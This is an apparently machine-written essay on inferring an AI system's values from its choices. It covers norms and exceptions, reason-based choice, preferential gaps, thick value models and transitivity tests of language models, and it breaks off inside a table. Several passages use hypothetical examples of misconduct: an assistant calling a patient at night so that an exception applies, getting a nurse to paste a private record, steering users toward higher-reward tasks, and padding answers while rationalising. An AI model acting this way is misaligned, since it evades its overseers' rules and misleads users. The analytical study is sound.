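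None of these answers shows whether the assistant has one privacy norm with an exception or two conflicting norms, one protecting privacy and one protecting life. The difference would matter if saving the patient required something other than opening a record, such as overriding a lock on the medicine cabinet. A duty to protect life might justify that, but an exception to the privacy rule wouldn't. Kasenberg and colleagues leave conflicts between norms to future work, and Makarova and Abbas don't yet address them.

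An agent can also get around a norm by creating the conditions for one of its exceptions. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking. If the assistant may open a record whenever the patient is unreachable, it could phone her at three in the morning, get no answer, and open the record. An auditor who looked only for violations would miss this.

An agent can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, without using any exception. The assistant could leave the record closed and ask the nurse to paste its contents into the chat. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that neither rigid rules nor learning from data alone can capture what a norm is for, and that norm learning also needs common-sense inference. In the clinic, the auditor would have to realise that the rule is about who sees the patient's information, and replace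 "the record is open" with a proposition about who has seen that information.

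## The view that values are reasons, not preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that values consist of reasons. For example, an auditor who realises that a privacy rule is about who sees a patient's information has learned the reason for the rule. On this view, an agent works out its preferences from its reasons, so a record of its choices shows its preferences but not the reasons behind them.

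Suppose two assistants at the clinic both ask the nurse instead of opening the patient's record. The first asks because the patient hasn't given permission, and the second because the nurse sometimes catches booking errors. Their logs are identical, so any ranking inferred from them will be too. But once the patient gives permission, the first will open the record, while the second will keep asking the nurse.

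In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out this view at length. They write mainly about human values, but most of their points apply to any observed agent. They call "preference" a *thin* concept because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Honesty, health and beauty are *thick* concepts, which both describe something and evaluate it. To judge whether a reply is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the reply got them closer to it.

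Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The agent first evaluates its options by each of its values separately. It then *commensurates* the results, weighing them against each other in the present context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, it decides. An assistant that rates its jobs for speed, usefulness and cost, and picks whichever job wins on two of the three, ranks the jobs consistently on each value. Any cycle in its choices comes from how it combines those rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not be enough to recover the earlier stages, and suggest that language models' knowledge of evaluative words could help.

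### A formal theory of reasons

Dietrich and List (2013) offer a more exact version of this view in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. A *motivating reason* is a proposition that can affect the agent's preference for the options it is true of. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of such reasons. The agent prefers X to Y if the weighing relation ranks the reasons true of X above those true of Y.

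The assistant that cares about permission might have two motivating reasons, "this is quick" and "this respects the patient's wishes":

| Option | Reasons true of it | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Open the record with permission | Quick, respects her wishes | 1 |
| Ask the nurse | Respects her wishes | 2 |
| Open the record without permission | Quick | 3 |

This ranking also covers options that nobody has observed. If the patient fills in a form stating which appointment she needs, reading the form is quick and respects her wishes, so it ranks as high as opening the record with permission. Preferences can change when the reasons do. If speed stops mattering at night, asking the nurse becomes as good as opening the record with permission, even though the weighing relation has not changed.

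In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List let reasons refer to the context, so "this is the last apple" can be one of the polite guest's reasons. According to a summary by the Paris School of Economics, the approach is attractive because a preference relation fitted to observed choices only "postdicts" them, whereas reasons can carry over to new options.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this is essentially *multi-attribute utility theory*, which computes an option's utility from its features, with a new name and some added flexibility. The objection has merit, because Dietrich and List assume that preferences are complete and transitive for any fixed set of motivating reasons, so with finitely many options a utility function would fit them. The flexibility is also a problem. An analyst who may pick new motivating reasons for every choice can explain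 any behavior, as can one who treats the menu as part of each option's description. Reasons are a real alternative to utility functions only if they sometimes fail to produce a ranking.

### Options that an agent can't rank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Its main example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the *small improvement argument*.

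*Beyond Preferences* applies the idea to preferences, using the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country with no political freedom. This person may have a *preferential gap*, a gap in their ranking that no utility function can represent. *The Shutdown Problem* gives a way to identify such gaps from an agent's choices. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it wouldn't reliably choose either one. It is indifferent between them if every improvement or worsening of an option would give it a preference. If some improvement or worsening would still leave it without a preference, it has a gap.

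Let A be debugging, A+ debugging with a slightly better tool, and B translating. Two assistants might answer forced choices like this:

| Comparison | Indifferent assistant | Assistant with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% |
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over B | 95% | 50% |

Both assistants value the better tool, and an auditor who asked only about A and B couldn't tell them apart. The third comparison distinguishes them, and the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce only the indifferent assistant's answers.

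A Thurstone model, however, can predict nearly the same choices as a gap in the ranking would, even though it ranks every option. Suppose A and B have a mean utility of 0 and A+ has a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.43 for both versions of debugging and 5 for translating, the model predicts that the assistant will choose A+ over A 95% of the time, A over B 50% of the time, and A+ over B 58% of the time. A larger standard deviation for translating would bring the 58% closer to 50%. The test therefore rules out exact indifference, but a defender of the one-utility view can still say that the assistant has a complete ranking and is very erratic about translating.

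Philosophers disagree about how to explain the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist. The chooser may not know enough about the careers, or "at least as good as" may be too vague to settle the comparison. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options are comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. All these accounts allow a person to pick either career, both before and after the small improvement, so these choices can't show which account is right.

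*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) cites a 1959 warning by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive". Letting people choose several options from a menu helps reveal real ties. In the experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 83% of the subjects whose preferences the analysis recovered had at least one tie.

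Letting language models answer "I can't compare these" may not reliably show where their preferences have gaps. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model someone's ranking of single items, then asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. The ranking doesn't settle the answer if, for example, one bundle contains only the top item and the other contains the next 20. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, usually without mentioning that they had assumed a rule. In another task, a "not enough information" option helped Gemini identify unanswerable questions, but led Claude to choose it when an answer existed. These questions were about other people's preferences, but an auditor would have reason to distrust the same models'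 reports of gaps in their own preferences.

### Why gaps might matter in an AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some gaps in an AI system's preferences would make it safer. Suppose an assistant's total reward adds up across tasks, and it earns 10 for a translation and 4 for a debugging job. It would then gain 6 by persuading a user who wants debugging to ask for a translation instead. If the assistant has preferences only between plans with the same sequence of tasks, and gaps between all others, it will do each task well without steering the user. The idea builds on Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist being shut down. An auditor who fitted one utility function to all of this assistant's work would wrongly predict that it manipulates users.

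Researchers disagree about whether capable agents would keep such gaps. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves until their preferences are complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the related claim that gaps force an agent into *dominated* strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If the theorems hold, an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, but the theorems don't show that training would preserve the gaps.

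*Beyond Preferences* suggests representing gaps in human preferences by replacing the single utility with a list of numbers, one for each value, or with a range. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI assistants must model these gaps explicitly.

### Thick models of value

Lists and ranges can leave options unranked, but they don't record why an agent values anything. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose *thick models of value*, which store values and norms together with some of their structure. They contrast these models with two current alternatives, preference rankings and written principles. A preference ranking mixes values with habits, addictions and social pressure, so someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of her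 boss. Written principles can express anything, but they don't specify how to apply them. An AI told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the material without answering.

Edelman and colleagues describe in detail a version in which each value is an *attentional policy*, a record of what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. Other thick models could link a norm to the community that practises it, store the justification for a value, or record that one value improves on another by correcting an omission.

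A language model collects attentional policies by interviewing people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When they reflected on what mattered in the choice, they mentioned things like the chance to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. These judgments form a *moral graph*, from which an algorithm picks the values that a group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This figure measures whether people accept the graph, not whether the graph predicts what they do.

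For duties and rights, Edelman and colleagues suggest *contractualist* reasoning, which looks for rules that people could justify to everyone affected. In their example, an AI moderator enforces a rule against slurs by banning members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Applying the rule this rigidly would be hard to justify to those members, so the moderator should make an exception.

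A thick model for the clinic might store the rule about permission with its justification, for instance that patients should decide who sees their information. Given that justification, the assistant would break the rule by asking the nurse to paste the record into the chat, even if it never opened the record itself. If a patient has collapsed and her doctor needs to know her allergies, the system would assess whether she could reasonably object to someone checking. She probably couldn't, so the exception follows from the justification and nobody has to list emergencies in advance. But a system that reasons about exceptions can also justify bad ones, and people who agree on the justification may still disagree about whether patients' right to decide is absolute.

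Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They designed the models to capture human values. An auditor who wanted a thick model of an AI's values would have to interview the AI and then decide how much of its account to believe.

### Does training explain why models look like utility maximisers?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) that the field's reliance on preferences distorts its results. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. They found the papers by following citations of four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, and this method may have raised the last two figures.

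*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, found that larger models have more coherent preferences. Smart and colleagues argue that this is no surprise, because developers train models according to the axioms of rational choice, and so the models behave as utility theory predicts.

This argument is missing a step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for writing replies that score well. It doesn't directly reward coherent preferences, and a model could score well while playing a character with inconsistent ones. Human raters may favour replies that sound consistent, which would supply the missing step, but the argument needs evidence that they do.

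If Smart and colleagues are right, training on human feedback should make models more coherent, and a single ranking should describe them well. The evidence so far offers little support for this. Among the Llama models tested for transitivity, only chat-trained versions violated it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* had open-weight models compare jokes, dilemmas for driverless cars, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, using four wordings of each question and both orders of the options. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A more direct test would give the questions from *Utility Engineering* to the same model before and after different kinds of training.

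Even if training produced the coherence, the utilities could still be real, just as a person raised to be honest may really be honest. The critique is stronger against the prediction that any sufficiently intelligent agent will become a utility maximiser. If developers built the coherence in, finding it in their models is poor evidence that other minds would develop it by themselves.

### Separating a value from what accompanies it

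Even an observer who looks for values may mistake something superficial for one. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might infer that she wants family doctors. That would fit all her choices, but it would lead to bad advice, such as recommending a family doctor who explains little.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models handle this problem. It pairs 11 values, such as justice and avoiding harm, with features that people regard as superficial, such as formal language. A language model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always prefers, say, a harm-avoiding and formal AI agent to a just and informal one. The test question then swaps the features, so the model must predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding but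 informal agent or a just but formal one.

The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, and each did so less than half the time. Within model families, larger versions generally did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The results varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may do better.

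The value and the superficial feature explain the earlier choices equally well, so a low score isn't exactly a mistake. This is also why 40 examples helped no more than 5. The score shows which explanation a model tends to use when the choices fit both. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value the user held, 91% of the people's predictions matched it. But those people didn't have to infer the value from choices, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do at the models' task.

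The benchmark measures how models interpret someone else's choices, not what the models value. Its results still give an auditor reason for caution if she uses one AI to infer another's values from its logs. She can also use the benchmark's design in her own tests. If every private record at the clinic is stored in a system that often crashes, the assistant may be avoiding the system rather than the breach of privacy. Moving some private records to a reliable system would help her distinguish between the two explanations.

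### Testing stated reasons

The main objection to inferring reasons is that an agent's account of them may be a *rationalisation*, which makes a choice look sensible but played no part in producing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify actions even if they don't cause them. That may be good enough for an AI that is trying to help someone, since it should act on considerations the person would endorse, but an auditor needs to know what caused the AI's choices. For example, a model might pad its answers because human raters rewarded length, and explain that it wants to be thorough. Thoroughness is a good justification, but it won't predict what the model does when a longer answer isn't more thorough. The models that compared bundles relied on a rule they seldom mentioned, so a record of their stated reasons would usually have omitted it.

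A related objection is that thick descriptions are hard to score. Observed choices can refute a Bradley–Terry model, but "This assistant values integrity" is compatible with many choices, and when one doesn't fit, a defender can reinterpret integrity or add another value. Edelman and colleagues answer that preference methods also depend on a theory of values, because somebody has to decide which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about. This is true, but a preference model's predictions can still be shown wrong, however the comparisons were chosen.

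Some researchers have made named values testable by giving up part of the structure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can predict drivers' routes because they score a value such as efficiency by journey time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that many values don't reduce to a feature of the option. Judging whether an action is *universalisable*, for example, involves imagining what would happen if everyone did it.

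Reasons can be tested in the same way if the analyst writes them down before looking at the choices. The two assistants that ask the nurse make different predictions once permission and the nurse's error-checking vary separately:

| Situation | Assistant that cares about permission | Assistant that worries about errors |
|---|---|---|
| No permission, nurse checks for errors | Asks the nurse | Asks the nurse |
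| Permission, nurse checks for errors | Opens the record | Asks the nurse |
| No permission, nurse doesn't check | Asks the nurse | Opens the record |
| Permission, nurse doesn't check | Opens the record | Opens the record |

The original log covers only the top row. Observing the middle two would show which consideration affects each assistant's choices, without relying on its self-report. But a utility function that included both features would predict the same choices in all four rows, so these observations wouldn't show that values are something other than preferences.

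## Are inconsistent AI choices noise or structure?

Several rankings, pair-by-pair scores and stored reasons are worth the extra effort only if an AI's inconsistent choices contain information that a single ranking leaves out, and they may not. Most language models sample their answers randomly, so some inconsistency is due to chance. Some also comes from how the auditor asks the question, such as which option she lists first. Tests from 2025 and 2026 separate these explanations with varying success.

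### Violations of strong transitivity

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* is the most direct attempt to show structure. The study had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of items within each of four sets of 50: jokes, pedestrians in driverless-car dilemmas, US cities and isotopes. It measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity by calculating, for each triple, how far the rate of choosing A over C fell below the higher of the rates for A over B and B over C.

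Even an agent with one ranking will show some shortfalls if there is randomness in its answers. The researchers simulated such an agent 1,000 times, assuming that its choice between two items depends only on how far apart they are in the ranking. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. With the wording and order of the question fixed, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas. For Gemma 4 31B it was between 1 and 3 points. All seven models are fairly small, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

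The paper concludes that no single ranking with random error could have produced these choices. That follows only if the error is equally large for every item, which a Thurstone model doesn't assume. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The agent then picks A over B almost every time, B over C 58% of the time and A over C 66% of the time. Its rate of choosing A over C is 34 points lower than its rate of choosing A over B, even though it has one ranking and is only erratic about C.

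*Utility Engineering* fitted a Thurstone model of this kind, so violations of strong transitivity don't refute it. Violations of weak transitivity, in which the majority choices form a cycle, are stronger evidence against it. In the one example the researchers give, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Their tables don't show how often such cycles occur.

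They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some share of random answers. They held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time, so a mixture that only fitted noise should have predicted those pairs badly. In most cases the fitted mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and the isotopes. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to 4.9.

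Some of these rankings may reflect distinct values. When the researchers fitted the same mixture to people's answers to the dilemmas, a ranking that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of choices, and one that favors doctors and executives for 26%. The rankings from the factual tasks are harder to interpret this way. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% place Denver as the third-largest US city, while the ranking with the most weight places it 41st of the 50 cities. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the country. These rankings reflect confusion about Denver's size, and a single ranking with a very large variance for Denver would predict similar choices.

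We therefore need a comparison between the mixture and a Thurstone model with separate variances, which the researchers don't report. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons. Their results also suggest that uneven noise matters. For Gemma 4 31B, the transitivity test rejected a single ranking with even noise in all four tasks. In three of them, the mixture put all its weight on one ranking, so something other than a mixture must have caused those violations.

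### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistencies by making an option gradually better. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form a ladder. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the most intense happiness of that person's life. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover.

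They compared each of the seven steps with 30 fixed alternatives, with 20 trials per comparison, ten in each order. As the ladder option improves, a model should pick it over the same alternative at least as often as before. If the rate ever fell from one step to the next, the whole curve counted as a failure.

The test covered 16 configurations of models that included GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B. Developers have since released stronger successors to several. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, though the screening had favoured ladders with an obvious order. When they compared each step with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the curves showed a rate of choosing the ladder's step that never fell as the steps improved. *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the MINT lab, shows GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between the happiness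 ladder and saving one alligator from death. Its rate of choosing happiness fell twice as the steps improved.

Some of this inconsistency could be due to chance, because each rate is estimated from 20 trials. Ajayi and colleagues give 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a curve that passes. If these were an agent's true rates and we estimated each one from 20 independent trials, the seven estimates would come out in the right order only about 40% of the time. An agent with perfectly ordered preferences could therefore score below the average model. An agent with steady preferences, picking the ladder option 99% of the time at every step, would pass only 31% of the time, because a single different choice at a late step is enough to fail it.

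The actual trials probably contained less noise than this. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, and most of the observed rates were close to 0 or 100%. Small differences between runs can still change an answer, and the headline score doesn't show how many curves failed by chance. To find out, we would need to simulate agents with ordered preferences and the same variation between runs.

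The paper's other statistics don't resolve this question. A test for an upward trend was significant for 77.2% of the curves, and the best-fitting curve that never reverses accounted for about 93% of the variation in the rates. So the models respond to the steps, and most of the dips are small. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect every topic equally, but models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on life and species and only 38% on personal freedom. However, noise changes more choices when two options are close, so models would fail more often on topics with closer comparisons even if the noise were the same.

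Many failures also aren't cycles. If a model picks the ladder option 90% of the time at one step and 80% at the next, the curve fails, but the model still favours the ladder option at both. The drop breaks strong transitivity, and uneven noise could cause it. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above 50% to below it. The score is also lenient, since a model that never picks the ladder option passes every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat.

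### Tests that look for cycles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* looked for cycles in AI models' choices between gambles. In one set, the gambles run from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00 in four small steps. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles like these in 1969 to detect people who use a threshold rule. These people choose the larger prize when the chances are nearly equal and the better chance when the chances clearly differ, just as the threshold assistant switched between speed and usefulness.

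The researchers used five sets of gambles, six ways of writing them and ten versions of Llama 2 and 3, both now old. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, and found only 11 cases of substantial evidence for intransitivity. However, some results were inconclusive because there were only 20 answers per pair. A model that always picks the first option would also appear transitive, because its choices split evenly once both orders of each pair are combined.

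A test of moral choices found far more cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, to compare pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle and say which violation was worse. The test used seven principles, six levels of severity and two presentation orders, which made 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 in total. The researchers read each choice probability directly from the first token of the answer, so none of the results are due to small samples.

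In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched all the majority choices. The other 24 contained at least one cycle. The choices are still far from random, since coin flips would avoid a cycle only 0.24% of the time. Seven options form 21 pairs, which allow about 2.1 million patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of those patterns are rankings. A stricter test required every choice to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

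Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of rankings could explain the probabilities in only 13 sets. This counts against the idea that models generally switch between several consistent rankings. However, their test requires an exact fit, while the mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings* only had to predict better than a single ranking.

The choices depended heavily on which story came first. Swapping the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of the Grok comparisons, it nearly reversed the ranking.

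A preference for the first position can create a cycle in an agent that has only one ranking. Suppose an agent ranks C above B and B above A, with a gap of 1 between neighbours in log-odds, and being listed first adds 1.5 to an option's score. If the auditor always lists A before B, B before C and A before C, the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 62% of the time. The cycle disappears when she also asks every question in reverse and averages the results:

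| Comparison | A first, then B, then C | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| C over B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| C over A | 62% | 97% | 80% |

Each of the 60 sets used only one order for each pair, so some of the 24 failures could have arisen this way. The same problem affects the check in *Multiple latent orderings* that held wording and order fixed. That paper's main analysis combined both orders, but it also combined four wordings, and a model might have a different ranking for each wording.

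When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets, four of the five models each had a consistent ranking. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The researchers call the average ranking an artefact of averaging. That may be right, but they averaged over both order, which removes a position effect, and severity, which blends questions about different stories. Averaging only the two orders at each level of severity would show how many cycles remain.

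### Extra options and prices

Choices can also break the assumptions behind a utility function without forming a cycle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models on investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always rejected an investment with a lower return and higher risk than another. They did much worse on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third appears. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two changed how strongly the models preferred one over the other, and so did moving an option to another position on the menu.

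We know these shifts are systematic because the researchers could read the logits of the open-weight models directly. The shifts change the strength of a preference far more often than its direction. Suppose a third option lowers A's lead over B by 1 in log-odds. If the lead was 3, the chance of choosing A over B falls from 95% to 88%, and an auditor who records only the winner will miss the change. If the lead was 0.3, the chance falls from 57% to 33% and the preference reverses.

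Price judgments are another case where the strength and direction of preferences don't match. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) described a customer's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It asked them how much the customer would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to find it as good as another.

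A model's valuations of two options should agree with its direct answer about what discount would make them equally attractive. Suppose it values one hotel room at $300 and another at $240, and the rooms cost $200 and $160. The first room is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $80 more, so the second should need a $20 discount to match the first. If the model's direct answer is $50, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

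Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested nine groups of questions per model. Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2 to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45% for hotels. But the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, so the models' rankings were much more stable than their prices. The models were making judgments about an imagined customer. People's own answers about what they would pay also vary with the question, so a fair standard would require giving humans the same test.

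### Do next-word predictors have to cycle?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that preference cycles follow from how language models work. An agent with desires picks the action it values most, while a language model picks the words most likely to follow the prompt. If several rankings of A, B and C are plausible continuations, the model's answers combine them much as an election combines votes, which can produce a cycle.

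In his example, the model gives these probabilities to the possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore choose in a cycle. Goldstein denies that this is noise around an underlying goal, because the token probabilities already explain exactly what the model does.

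The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers to different questions all come from a single set of probabilities over rankings. Goldstein defends this as a condition of ideal rationality, and adds that training for accurate prediction pushes models towards it. The second is that those probabilities are spread widely enough. If one ranking has more than half the probability, it wins every comparison, so there is no cycle. Goldstein argues that training discourages extreme confidence, but a probability just over 50% on one ranking is enough to prevent cycles.

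He also considers models that draw their answers at random. Such a model can produce a cycle if it sometimes follows one ranking and sometimes another. For example, if it follows the ranking A, B, C 90% of the time and C, B, A 10% of the time, its answers to three separate questions will form a cycle in 9% of runs, but the answers it gives most often to each question never will. An auditor who repeats each question would correctly attribute these cycles to chance.

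A trained model's logits also need not represent how plausible each ranking is. They could instead track how valuable each option is, which is how *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats them. If they did so consistently, the choices would be transitive. Goldstein replies that a system that selects words by their probability doesn't act on desires the way people do. But this objection concerns what counts as a desire, and it doesn't predict cycles. His argument explains how cycles could arise, but the near-perfect transitivity in the investment test suggests that they often don't.

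Goldstein accepts that a model might avoid cycles within one conversation. If it chose A over B and B over C earlier in the conversation, it can choose A over C to stay consistent. Most of the tests use a fresh conversation for each question, so they measure stability across conversations. An assistant working on one long task might be more consistent than the test results suggest.

### How both sets of results can be true

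Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models, yet nearly every later test found failures. The tests count different things:

| Test | What counts as a failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | A cycle among three varied outcomes | Under 1% of triples for the largest models |
| The Llama benchmark | Substantial evidence of intransitivity among five gambles | 11 of 600 Bayes factors |
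| Wasson and colleagues | At least one cycle among seven principles | 24 of 60 sets |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Any fall along a seven-step ladder | 40.5% of curves |
| *Multiple latent orderings* | A larger average shortfall from strong transitivity than one evenly noisy ranking produces | Nearly every model and task |
| Ford and colleagues | Answers that no single set of dollar values fits | 4 to 9 of 9 groups |

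A model can look much more coherent when we count triples than when we count whole sets, because each set contains many triples. A set of seven principles contains 35, so if 1% of triples cycled, up to 35% of sets would contain a cycle. That isn't far below the 40% that Wasson and colleagues found.

Choices are also less consistent when the options are close in value. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are so varied that a random triple rarely contains two that are nearly tied. Two similar gambles, or two moral violations of the same severity, are much closer, so small effects of position, wording or a third option can reverse the choice. In the investment test, preferences reversed only near indifference.

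Chance alone can't explain the results. Position and extra options affect the token probabilities themselves, and repeating the price questions doesn't make the two kinds of answer agree. But most of this structure concerns how models respond to questions, and a single ranking with uneven noise and a position effect could produce much of it. The evidence for cycles in what a model values is weaker. The best evidence comes from Wasson and colleagues, who haven't shown that their cycles remain after averaging over both orders of the options.

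### Reasoning and further training

If inconsistencies come from hasty answers, letting a model reason first should reduce them. In the ladder test, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for Mini and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full-size model. The share rose by only 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and it dropped from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size mattered less than *Utility Engineering* would suggest, since Mini had a higher share than the full-size GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning.

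In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four conditions behind expected utility. Models that reasoned before choosing were consistently more likely to satisfy these conditions. Prompting a model to act afraid or angry, or altering its internal activity to the same effect, slightly lowered its score.

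Reasoning may help partly because these tests involve money. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models usually calculated each gamble's expected value and chose the higher one, and doing this correctly satisfies all four conditions. No such formula exists for weighing loyalty against fairness. In the ladder test, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 much more on life and species (from 56% to 90%) than on religion (from 7% to 10%). DeepSeek-R1 14B, which always reasons before it answers, needed more rankings for the driverless-car dilemmas than any other model in *Multiple latent orderings*.

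The evidence on further training is also mixed. All the Llama models that violated transitivity had been trained as chat assistants. This may only mean that they were more decisive, because a model that splits every pair evenly can't produce a cycle. In the ladder test, a base version of GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1% of curves, far fewer than the trained version. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a blend of many possible characters and later training selects among them. But the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so a tiny fall could fail a curve that 20 trials would have recorded as flat. Scoring both versions the same way would make the comparison fair.

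Training can make choices fit a chosen utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that an open model fine-tuned towards several levels of caution made investment choices that closely matched those targets. By contrast, Andrews cites an experiment in which giving a model a specialist role in the prompt, such as biotechnology expert, made its purchases much less consistent. He recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since there is no reason to expect a model to show the same preferences in two different roles.

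### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with options likely to produce cycles, such as jobs that trade usefulness against speed. It would include both close and distant pairs. The auditor would ask about every pair in both orders, keep the wording and the role fixed, and average her results only over the order. She would then repeat the test with a second wording to see if the same cycles return.

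If the model answers in one token, she could read the probabilities directly. If it reasons first, she would need many more than 20 trials. With 400 trials per pair, split evenly between the two orders of the options, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% is four standard errors above an even split. She should also retest every apparent cycle with new answers, because a search through thousands of triples will find some cycles by chance.

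For each triple, she would look at the chances of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three accounts set different limits on them:

| Account | What the three probabilities can be |
|---|---|
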